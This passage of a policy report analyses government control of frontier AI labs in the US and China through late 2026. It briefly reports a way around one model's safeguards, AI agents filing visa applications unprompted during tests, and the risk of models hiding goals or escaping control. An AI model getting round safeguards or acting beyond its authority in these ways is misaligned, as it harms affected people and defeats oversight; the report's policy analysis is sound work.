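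unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since made Mythos 5.2 available to cybersecurity teams across the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. Organizations in an earlier pilot said they had confirmed at least 129,000 software flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Nine months after Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over the military, each government team must pass Anthropic's own verification programme before it can use the company's most sensitive product.

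### A commander or a customer

The dispute can look like a state trying to command a lab. A dissatisfied customer would have ended the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. Instead, the president barred the company from the whole federal government, and Hegseth tried to bar it from doing any business with defence contractors. Lin ruled that the government had used its sovereign power to regulate, not its power to choose its suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times the maximum annual value of its award. More than 100 corporate customers contacted it with fears or doubts about doing business with it.

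On this reading, the punishment mattered more for its effect on the rest of the industry than on the lab itself. If punishing one lab makes the others accept the Pentagon's terms in advance, officials won't need to give them orders. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. This effect is hard to measure because contracts don't show which limits a lab decided not to ask for.

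But the government did not get what it demanded. Anthropic kept both limits, and the Pentagon bought from another company. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the DPA but didn't try. A district judge suspended the broadest measures within a month. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. When Anthropic produced a model that officials especially wanted, they negotiated for it.

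The outcome favours the second reading, because Anthropic has lost defence business but kept the right to decide what it sells. The appeals court's ruling still leaves the Pentagon with more leverage than it had before. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, had it survived, would have given the state some control over who Anthropic's customers were, which is a feature of soft nationalization.

The Pentagon could switch because several labs had models of similar quality. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is so far ahead that no American competitor offers a substitute. A defence secretary refused by OpenBrain could not turn to "many other vendors", as Hegseth did, and would have to accept the company's terms or try to force it to change them. The events of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of what a government would do if one lab were far ahead. Mythos is the nearest real example. Officials chose to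 bargain in that case, but its maker was willing to supply it for a purpose that both sides supported.

### Buying models and directing research

The Pentagon does pay for some development. The 2025 awards covered prototypes, and Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security users. This work is similar to adapting a civilian product for military use, and paying for it does not give the Pentagon control over the labs' next general-purpose models. Although the Pentagon chooses which models enter its networks, the labs decide which models to build, how to train them and when to use them internally.

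Both scenarios depend on officials taking part in those decisions. Signs of this would include a contract that let officials start or stop a training run, a rule that kept researchers without security clearances off frontier models, or an order to give the government a new model before the lab used it. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, which shows that a lab can meet military security rules. The clearance let the company support classified projects but did not put its commercial research under those rules.

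Military use of AI has advanced further than state control of the labs. Fox News reports that the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war with Iran, with humans making the final decisions. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, says the military also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon bought these tools from companies it did not run. So even if the government never takes charge of a lab, powerful AI can enter the armed forces before anyone can verify its goals, a concern raised in *AI 2027*.

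The technology is still unevenly spread, however. One official told Vincent that he would not see staff about work they had not first run through AI. Another said he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox. He pays for Claude at home and says he gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on the government's systems.

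## How much authority Washington has taken over the labs

Outside its role as a customer, the US government has no general power to stop a frontier lab from training or releasing a model. In 2023 it required the labs to report on their largest projects, but Trump ended that requirement in 2025, and officials have since relied mostly on invitations, promises and threats. Both scenarios depend on officials having more authority than this.

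### From compulsory reports to a voluntary review

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, which was larger than any publicly known at the time, and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The Cairo Review argues that the order normalized the principle that frontier models are not merely private assets and that the state may demand exceptional visibility into them. Biden based the requirements on an existing law, the Defense Production Act (DPA), so Trump could end them without new legislation. He revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed regulation it had proposed.

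The nearest thing to a state programme is the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among 24 organizations that signed agreements to help. The energy secretary sets the programme's goals but has no authority over the companies' own research. The programme aims to apply AI to science, not to build superintelligence. It brings the companies' tools to scientists at the national laboratories, whereas Aschenbrenner's Project would move the companies' core researchers to a secure site.

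Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led officials to involve themselves more in the labs' release decisions. Some publicly likened the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). A draft order in May invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The review was voluntary, and the draft ruled out a licensing system. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president to argue that a 90-day review would slow American labs in their competition with China.

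On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline.

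This review would miss much of what goes wrong in *AI 2027*. The 30 days count back from a planned release, but OpenBrain uses its most dangerous models internally for months without planning to release them. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model hiding its goals would attract attention only if it was also a capable hacker.

Critics disagree about how voluntary the review is. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who says the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who writes of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but the machinery behind it significant. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around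 major launches. A lab that wants permits, chips or federal contracts has reasons to cooperate even if no rule requires it. The expectation is still weaker than a duty, because a lab that had already fallen out with the administration would lose little by ignoring it.

### An interrupted release

The Cairo Review regards a dispute over Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, as the first real test of the new arrangement. Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly warned officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government then temporarily restricted access to the model. Officials did not publicly provide evidence or specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

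While the restriction lasted, officials kept a finished model from customers, which meets the test for release approval on the range of state control. It is unclear who made the decision or under what authority. The Cairo Review suggests that the White House, the Commerce Department and probably the NSA improvised a process with the companies. The episode is therefore weak evidence of lasting authority, since a lab that refused the next request might win in court. But officials evidently could interrupt a release without a licensing law when they were alarmed and the company complied.

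Amazon's role suggests that the government could also control a release through cloud companies. Labs depend on a few of them to train models and serve customers. If a cloud company sides with the government, officials may be able to limit a model's use without giving its developer an order.

### Shares, and a phrase in a draft bill

Buntz reports that three days after signing the June order, Trump said his advisers would consider a plan for the public to own part of the AI companies. Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Buntz quotes Trump saying that his voters' economic views and those of Sanders "aren't that far apart".

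By early July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A few days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). In an interview on 28 September, Trump gave a flat no when asked about nationalizing the frontier labs, according to the Italian outlet TGCOM24 (*IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). He was more open to stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

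The idea is less far-fetched than it would have been under earlier presidents. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count of the stakes taken during Trump's second term, all without approval from Congress, by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia too, but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

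Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so a 5 percent stake would be worth $65 billion. The federal government's whole portfolio of company stakes had cost about $10 billion by February, most of it for a tenth of Intel. To acquire a stake of that size in a frontier lab, the government would probably need money from Congress, a gift from the company or a tax like the one Sanders proposes.

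Even then, 5 percent of the votes would not let officials choose a lab's research or its managers. A "golden share" with a veto, like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel, could give them more say. Pressure on individuals may matter more than either. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Days later he suggested that Intel give the government a 10 percent stake, and the chief executive agreed. CBS News also reports that the White House was instrumental in returning Jensen Huang to his post as chief executive of Nvidia after a series of scandals. No lab has reported similar interference in who runs it.

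Hard nationalization has appeared in proposed legislation only as a possibility. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a passage about artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan. The draft has no legal force, but it presents the option to legislators before a crisis.

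### Promises after a summer of incidents

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic attended the White House signing of what officials call an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington was considering giving it legal force.

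The accord was short on dates until officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the commitments they agreed on:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
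- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for these controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

This resembles financial auditing, in which a company pays an outside firm to check its accounts and a board committee reads the findings. But auditors of listed companies answer to a regulator and face penalties for misconduct. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the government cannot stop a training run if the auditor finds a problem. The board committees also differ from the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* because their members would work for the company's owners.

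Five days after the signing, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and has 120 days to make recommendations, which makes them due around 1 February 2027. Under its charter, according to Hindustan Times, the Force must consider whether the law should require labs to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. It must also consider the harm that excessive regulation could do.

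Its members have taken different positions. Emil Michael, a vice chair, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, while JD Vance, another member, has read *AI 2027*. Sacks, who helped stop the May order, is an external participant. The members can recommend a reporting law, but Congress would have to pass it unless Trump again stretched an existing statute such as the DPA.

Clayton has been firmer than the charter. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the Force told labs in mid-October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". According to MeriTalk, Clayton cited an example the next day. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company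 to help those affected, patch their systems and keep it from happening again. He added that developers are responsible if their products hack a website.

The threat behind such requests is criminal prosecution. The June order also directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI agents to access computers unlawfully. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September, "You know what the guardrail is? The Department of Justice." In a *60 Minutes* interview in November, he claimed that the department had told the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail" over something bad the company was doing with AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), Trump agreed when the interviewer, Ross Douthat, suggested that the executive had then changed everything.

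Trump named neither the executive nor the conduct, so the story cannot be checked. If it is true, a phone call changed a lab's behaviour more than the published measures are known to have. But prosecutors have less power than Trump implies. The main federal hacking law generally punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and it is unclear how it applies to a company whose AI agent breaks in without instructions. Criminal law also mostly punishes harm after it happens, which would be too late if an AI had already escaped control.

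Stronger rules may come from California or Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that in November California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal standards and treat AI that trains its own successors as a separate catastrophic risk.

The new Congress that meets in January will be more receptive to such bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Passing an AI bill over a filibuster would take four Republican senators. Overriding Trump's veto would take 11, along with up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin wants strong rules, but he doubts that they could win that many Republican votes at current levels of concern without being weakened. He thinks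 narrower measures with support in both parties, such as security requirements for model weights, have a better chance.

### Danger as the accelerator, China as the brake

| Measure | Binding on the labs? | Who decides | Place on the range of control | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule, 2023–25 | Yes, until Trump revoked the order | Commerce Department | Reporting duties | Expected dangers of powerful models |
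| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Only on what they agree to do | Energy Department | Contracts | Competition for technological leadership |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | No | The NSA chooses the models, and labs choose whether to take part | Below reporting duties | Mythos's hacking ability |
| Restriction on Fable 5, 2026 | In practice, for a time | Unclear | Release approval | A reported way around safeguards |
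| Talks on stakes, from June 2026 | No | The president and each company | Equity stake, if one follows | A wish to share the profits |
| Blackburn's draft | No | Congress | Up to seizure | Fear of superintelligence |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | No | Company boards | Below reporting duties | Incidents, judging by the controls it covers |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No | Trump, on its advice | Reporting duties, if he acts on it | Incidents, and a wish to keep America's lead |

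Aschenbrenner expects fear of China to help push the government to take control of the labs. So far, officials have moved towards control when they learned of a dangerous capability or an incident, and fear of China has more often held them back. Trump's allies cited DeepSeek to defend the repeal of Biden's AI order. Fear of China also helped cut a voluntary review from 90 days to 30. When Douthat asked Trump in November why the dangers of AI did not worry him, Trump replied, "So we're racing China, and that makes it worth the risk." A wish to stay ahead did help start the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force, but neither gives officials much power over the labs.

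This fits the critics' claim that race talk weakens safety rules, but it fits less well with the expectation that the same talk will produce state control. Race framing could lead to either, depending on what leaders think wins races. Trump thinks private companies do, and he told TIME (2026) that regulation "can put you out of business" and that America was winning "by a lot". A president who blamed the companies' weak security for China's progress could use the same rivalry to justify taking control of them.

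Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is already stealing American model weights. If a theft became public, fear of China might lead Congress to require the labs to meet strict security standards, which would be the first binding step of soft nationalization. In *AI 2027*, too, a theft brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain.

### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review does not expect a sudden takeover of the labs. It predicts a staged escalation:

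1. **Visibility.** Labs report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and officials test the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government has a say over some training runs and releases, and over who may use the riskiest capabilities.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs do classified development in secure facilities, depend on defence and intelligence contracts, and give the government priority in the use of their capacity.
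4. **Hard nationalization.** The state considers it seriously only if the earlier stages fail or a crisis occurs.

The American record does not follow this order neatly. Compulsory reporting came first and then disappeared. With Fable 5, officials used a second-stage power before they had rebuilt the first stage. Parts of the third stage have arrived too, since Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. The stages are better understood as separate kinds of control that a government can gain or lose in any order, so progress on one does not show that the next is coming.

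The Cairo Review also concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway". Under this report's definition, which excludes voluntary cooperation, that is true of the Fable 5 episode but not of the standing arrangements. Labs can still decline the June review, and the accord leaves compliance to their boards.

Four triggers could move Washington to the third stage or beyond. One is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking or biology. Mythos came close enough to such a threshold to prompt the June order. Another is a loss of visibility, where officials learn of a training run or deployment too late or cannot evaluate it themselves. The visa applications were a minor case in which officials faced the consequences of a test they had not supervised, and Clayton asked for reports rather than command of the lab.

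The third trigger is military dependence. The Pentagon depended on Claude in early 2026, and when Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon tried to punish the company and then changed suppliers. The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a mild shock, and the White House cited it as a reason to deregulate. Each trigger has now occurred, at least in a weak form, and none has led to lasting government control. A stronger shock could have a different effect, but the DeepSeek case suggests that it need not lead a government to seek control of the labs.

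### How the predictions have fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. The graded predictions were mostly about AI capabilities and company resources, so they are of little use for judging the scenario's predictions about governments. The AI Futures Project did not assign the grades below, which cover political predictions as of early December 2026.

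| Prediction | Predicted date | What has happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: after a scare, Washington turns sombre and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–27 | Incidents led to an accord and a task force, but Trump says the risk "can be managed" | Partly fulfilled |
| *Situational Awareness*: a government AGI project exists in some form | 2027–28 | The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and does not direct the labs | Not yet due |
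| *Situational Awareness*: the leading labs join forces and their core researchers move to a secure site | 2027–28 | The labs remain competitors | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: China begins to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | The Cairo Review finds the state steering private firms, not absorbing them | Failed, on public evidence |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon expands its direct contracts with the leading lab | Late 2026 | It signed with four labs in mid-2025, then shut one of them out | Fulfilled early |
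| *AI 2027*: a lab shows officials an unreleased model with strong hacking ability | February 2027 | White House officials discussed Mythos with Anthropic in April 2026 | Fulfilled early |
| *AI 2027*: the president holds off on nationalization but tightens the lab's security terms | Early 2027 | Trump rejected nationalization in September 2026, with no known new security terms | Partly fulfilled, early |
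| *AI 2027*: military and intelligence staff join the lab's security team | Early 2027 | Anthropic's engineers have gone to the NSA instead | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: officials sit on a committee that can stop the use of a model | October 2027 | The accord relies on committees of company boards | Not yet due |

The predictions that have come true involve officials buying models, getting early access to them or declining to take over the labs. None involves officials giving a lab orders about its research. These results are a modest success for *AI 2027*, whose fictional president also listens to industry leaders before deciding against nationalization. They do not yet support the later part of the scenario, because every step that would give officials real command is dated 2027 or later.

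Those dates may slip. If events move at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 30 months between its publication and the committee's vote would become about 46, putting the vote in early 2029. But politics won't necessarily slow down as much as technology, and several of the political events happened earlier than the scenario predicted.

Other forecasts of nationalization are vaguer. The Cairo Review says the United States is not close to formal nationalization and expects labs to come to resemble defence contractors, privately owned but heavily supervised. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalization has already begun because it starts with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts. The two disagree mainly about what counts as nationalization. A government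 can subsidize a lab for years without gaining any say over its models. Neither forecast includes a probability, so neither can be scored as a probabilistic forecast.

Trump's outright refusal is the most specific statement, and he will be president for nearly all of the period in which Aschenbrenner expects The Project to begin. His refusal does not reliably predict what he would do after a disaster, since he signed the June order 12 days after abandoning a nearly identical one. But for The Project to begin on Aschenbrenner's schedule, Trump would have to change his mind or Congress would have to override him.

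## Whether China is racing and directing its labs

Trump defends the risks of AI by saying that America is racing China. Whether China is racing too depends on whether its leaders want superintelligence, whether they direct the labs that might build it, whether their military depends on those labs, and whether Chinese models are close enough to American ones to make a race tight. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, a government can control its labs but use them mainly to modernize factories, and private companies can pursue superintelligence in a country whose leaders care more about growth.

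### What Beijing says it wants

China's main AI policy aims to get the technology widely used. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. It targets a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Most of the plan concerns uses such as crop breeding, factory software, elder care and disaster warnings. A commentary in the South China Morning Post observes that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI but suggests ambitions beyond immediate applications. For example, the State Council wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and new model architectures, which a programme to build superintelligence would also need.

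The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, contains one clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development" (translation: the newsletter AI Safety in China, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). In *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the research firm Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. But the firm thinks the word "exploring" shows that Beijing is not yet convinced that current methods are the only route to AGI.

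Even the translation "AGI" is open to dispute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says that the Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which need not outperform humans at everything. Another replies that a five-year plan matters more than the earlier plans because its priorities usually affect officials' promotions. That argument would be stronger if Beijing had set a target, since officials can show that AI adoption rose in their province, but it is hard to see how their progress in exploring AGI would be measured.

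Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They did see a race among American companies, which used China to justify it. They wrote before the Five-Year Plan, but later analyses of the plan mostly agree with them. AI Safety in China finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one treats it as a way to raise productivity. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. This is close to the strategy that Jeffrey Ding's history of general-purpose technologies implies for a country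 that wants lasting power.

Other readers think the plan's language suggests a race. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), quotes military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". He sees striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan, because both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development. Some Chinese companies are also more ambitious than the published policy. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence his company's ultimate goal. If a company like Alibaba came close to building it, the Chinese government could adopt the goal late, much as Aschenbrenner expects the US government to do.

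Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, but one large enough to matter would need many advanced chips. Beijing's actions on chips are therefore better evidence than its published plans. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" for it while China builds its own chip industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* describes pressure from Chinese leaders to use domestic hardware.

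A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate the loser, would want its labs to buy every H200 they could. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to gain independence later, which fits a long contest better than a short race. However, Bessent has an interest in making American controls look successful, and Chinese labs may order fewer chips partly because they can rent or smuggle them.

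### How the state steers its labs

The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach as "state steering" rather than "nationalization." Officials already have so many ways to influence companies that they have less need to own them. The table compares these methods with the range of state control, from reporting duties to seizure.

| Tool | How officials use it | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessments | A company must register a chatbot before offering it to the public | Release approval |
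| Computing power | The state plans where data centres go and is building a network to share their capacity | Directed priorities, if officials decide who gets capacity |
| Procurement | Government bodies and state-owned companies buy computing services and models | Contracts |
| Party channels | Party organizations inside companies pass on what leaders want | Directed priorities, though outsiders rarely see it |
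| Small shareholdings | State funds take stakes, such as 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat | Equity stake |

Registration gives the Chinese government a standing power that the US government lacks. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register public generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass an assessment that includes tests for politically forbidden answers. But the rules exempt research and internal use, which the voluntary American review doesn't cover either.

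The best-known case of officials influencing a lab's technical choices also concerns chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips, and the model was late. Officials had enough influence to slow the lab down, but they evidently let it switch back. USCC adds that Chinese leaders have not put similar pressure on labs over how they train their models.

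Beijing is loosening its control in some respects. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan promises leading companies "greater autonomy" in state-funded projects, with more say over technical methods, partners and spending. Murphy thinks Beijing is trying to fix the old problem of Chinese breakthroughs coming disproportionately from state universities and institutes that know little about markets.

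The Cairo Review sees a paradox here. Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but a nationalized lab might lose its best engineers and fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers. That gives Beijing a reason not to pool its best researchers as it does in *AI 2027*. The Cairo Review expects Chinese leaders to consider harder measures under five conditions:

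- A lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies with other priorities.
- The state loses control over computing power, perhaps because labs rely on data centres abroad.

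Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions, and would formally seize a company only if it still couldn't control it. The fourth condition is closest to Beijing's motive in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's Mythos arguably met that condition in a mild form, and China did not seize a lab afterward.

American policy can also affect the last condition in opposite ways. If Washington stops Chinese labs from renting chips abroad, Beijing has one less reason to fear losing control of the labs. But the labs then depend more on domestic computing power, which the state plans, so officials gain influence over them without seizing anything.

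### What the Chinese military uses

China's leaders want AI in their armed forces. The defence publisher Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes moving the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told the American broadcaster VOA that the PLA hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

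The Cairo Review nevertheless claims there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. There is good evidence that the military wants to use the labs' models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a combat-support vehicle powered by DeepSeek's model. Researchers at Murphy's centre at Georgetown examined more than 2,800 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many newer civilian suppliers alongside traditional state-owned defence companies.

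None of this requires the labs to take part. DeepSeek and many of its Chinese competitors publish their models' weights, so a contractor can download a model and adapt it without asking. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had also adapted an American model, Meta's Llama, to build a tool for military intelligence.

American officials have accused Chinese labs of helping the military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, saying it had aided China's military modernization, which the company denied. That June, an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting military and intelligence operations and had provided services to PLA research institutions. The official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records, but Reuters could not verify them, and a mention in a procurement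 record does not show the lab knew about it.

These accusations are some evidence, so the Cairo Review's claim is too strong, though the Review may still be right that the labs are not deeply involved. The tenders also show what military units want to buy, but are weak evidence of what those units depend on in operations. It matters more for the takeover scenarios that the PLA can put a lab's model into its systems while the lab stays private and its managers know nothing about it.

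### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. That average is close to the six-month gap between DeepCent and OpenBrain in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*, but much longer than the two-month gap that makes the Oversight Committee afraid to pause in October 2027. A seven-month lead would leave time for the repair in the slowdown ending.

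The estimate predates most 2026 models and covers only models the public could use or test. American labs sometimes hold back their best systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so their real lead may be longer. A seven-month lag would also matter much more if AI sped up research as it does in *AI 2027*.

Chips are China's clearest weakness. Bessent told CNBC, without giving measurements, that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that American export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has. It wants to connect data centres in a national network that sends work wherever there is spare capacity. It also wants more organizations to use shared cloud services, because scattered small data centres compete for scarce chips and use them less efficiently. She cites a Chinese estimate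 that the cloud utilization rate is about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, where the law had been less settled. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop them doing this on a large scale. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750.

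DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, so the rule would apply even to a rental little more than a third of that size. A company might stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

The rule is not a complete ban. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get permission. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

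The rule may be legally vulnerable. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, temporarily as it turned out, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy.

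If the rule works, it will reduce the computing power available to Chinese labs and probably put them further behind. The rule also strengthens Beijing's case for making its own chips. Chinese labs have so far stayed within about a year of the frontier despite four years of controls, partly by using chips efficiently and partly by learning from American models.

### Copied answers and stolen files

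In *AI 2027*, China catches up by stealing a model's weights. The best-documented copying so far is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. USCC reports that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have been accused of large-scale distillation. In the case of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with its models by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. These figures come from a competitor that is also the alleged victim. If they are right, DeepSeek, the lab that most alarmed Washington, made by far the fewest exchanges of the three.

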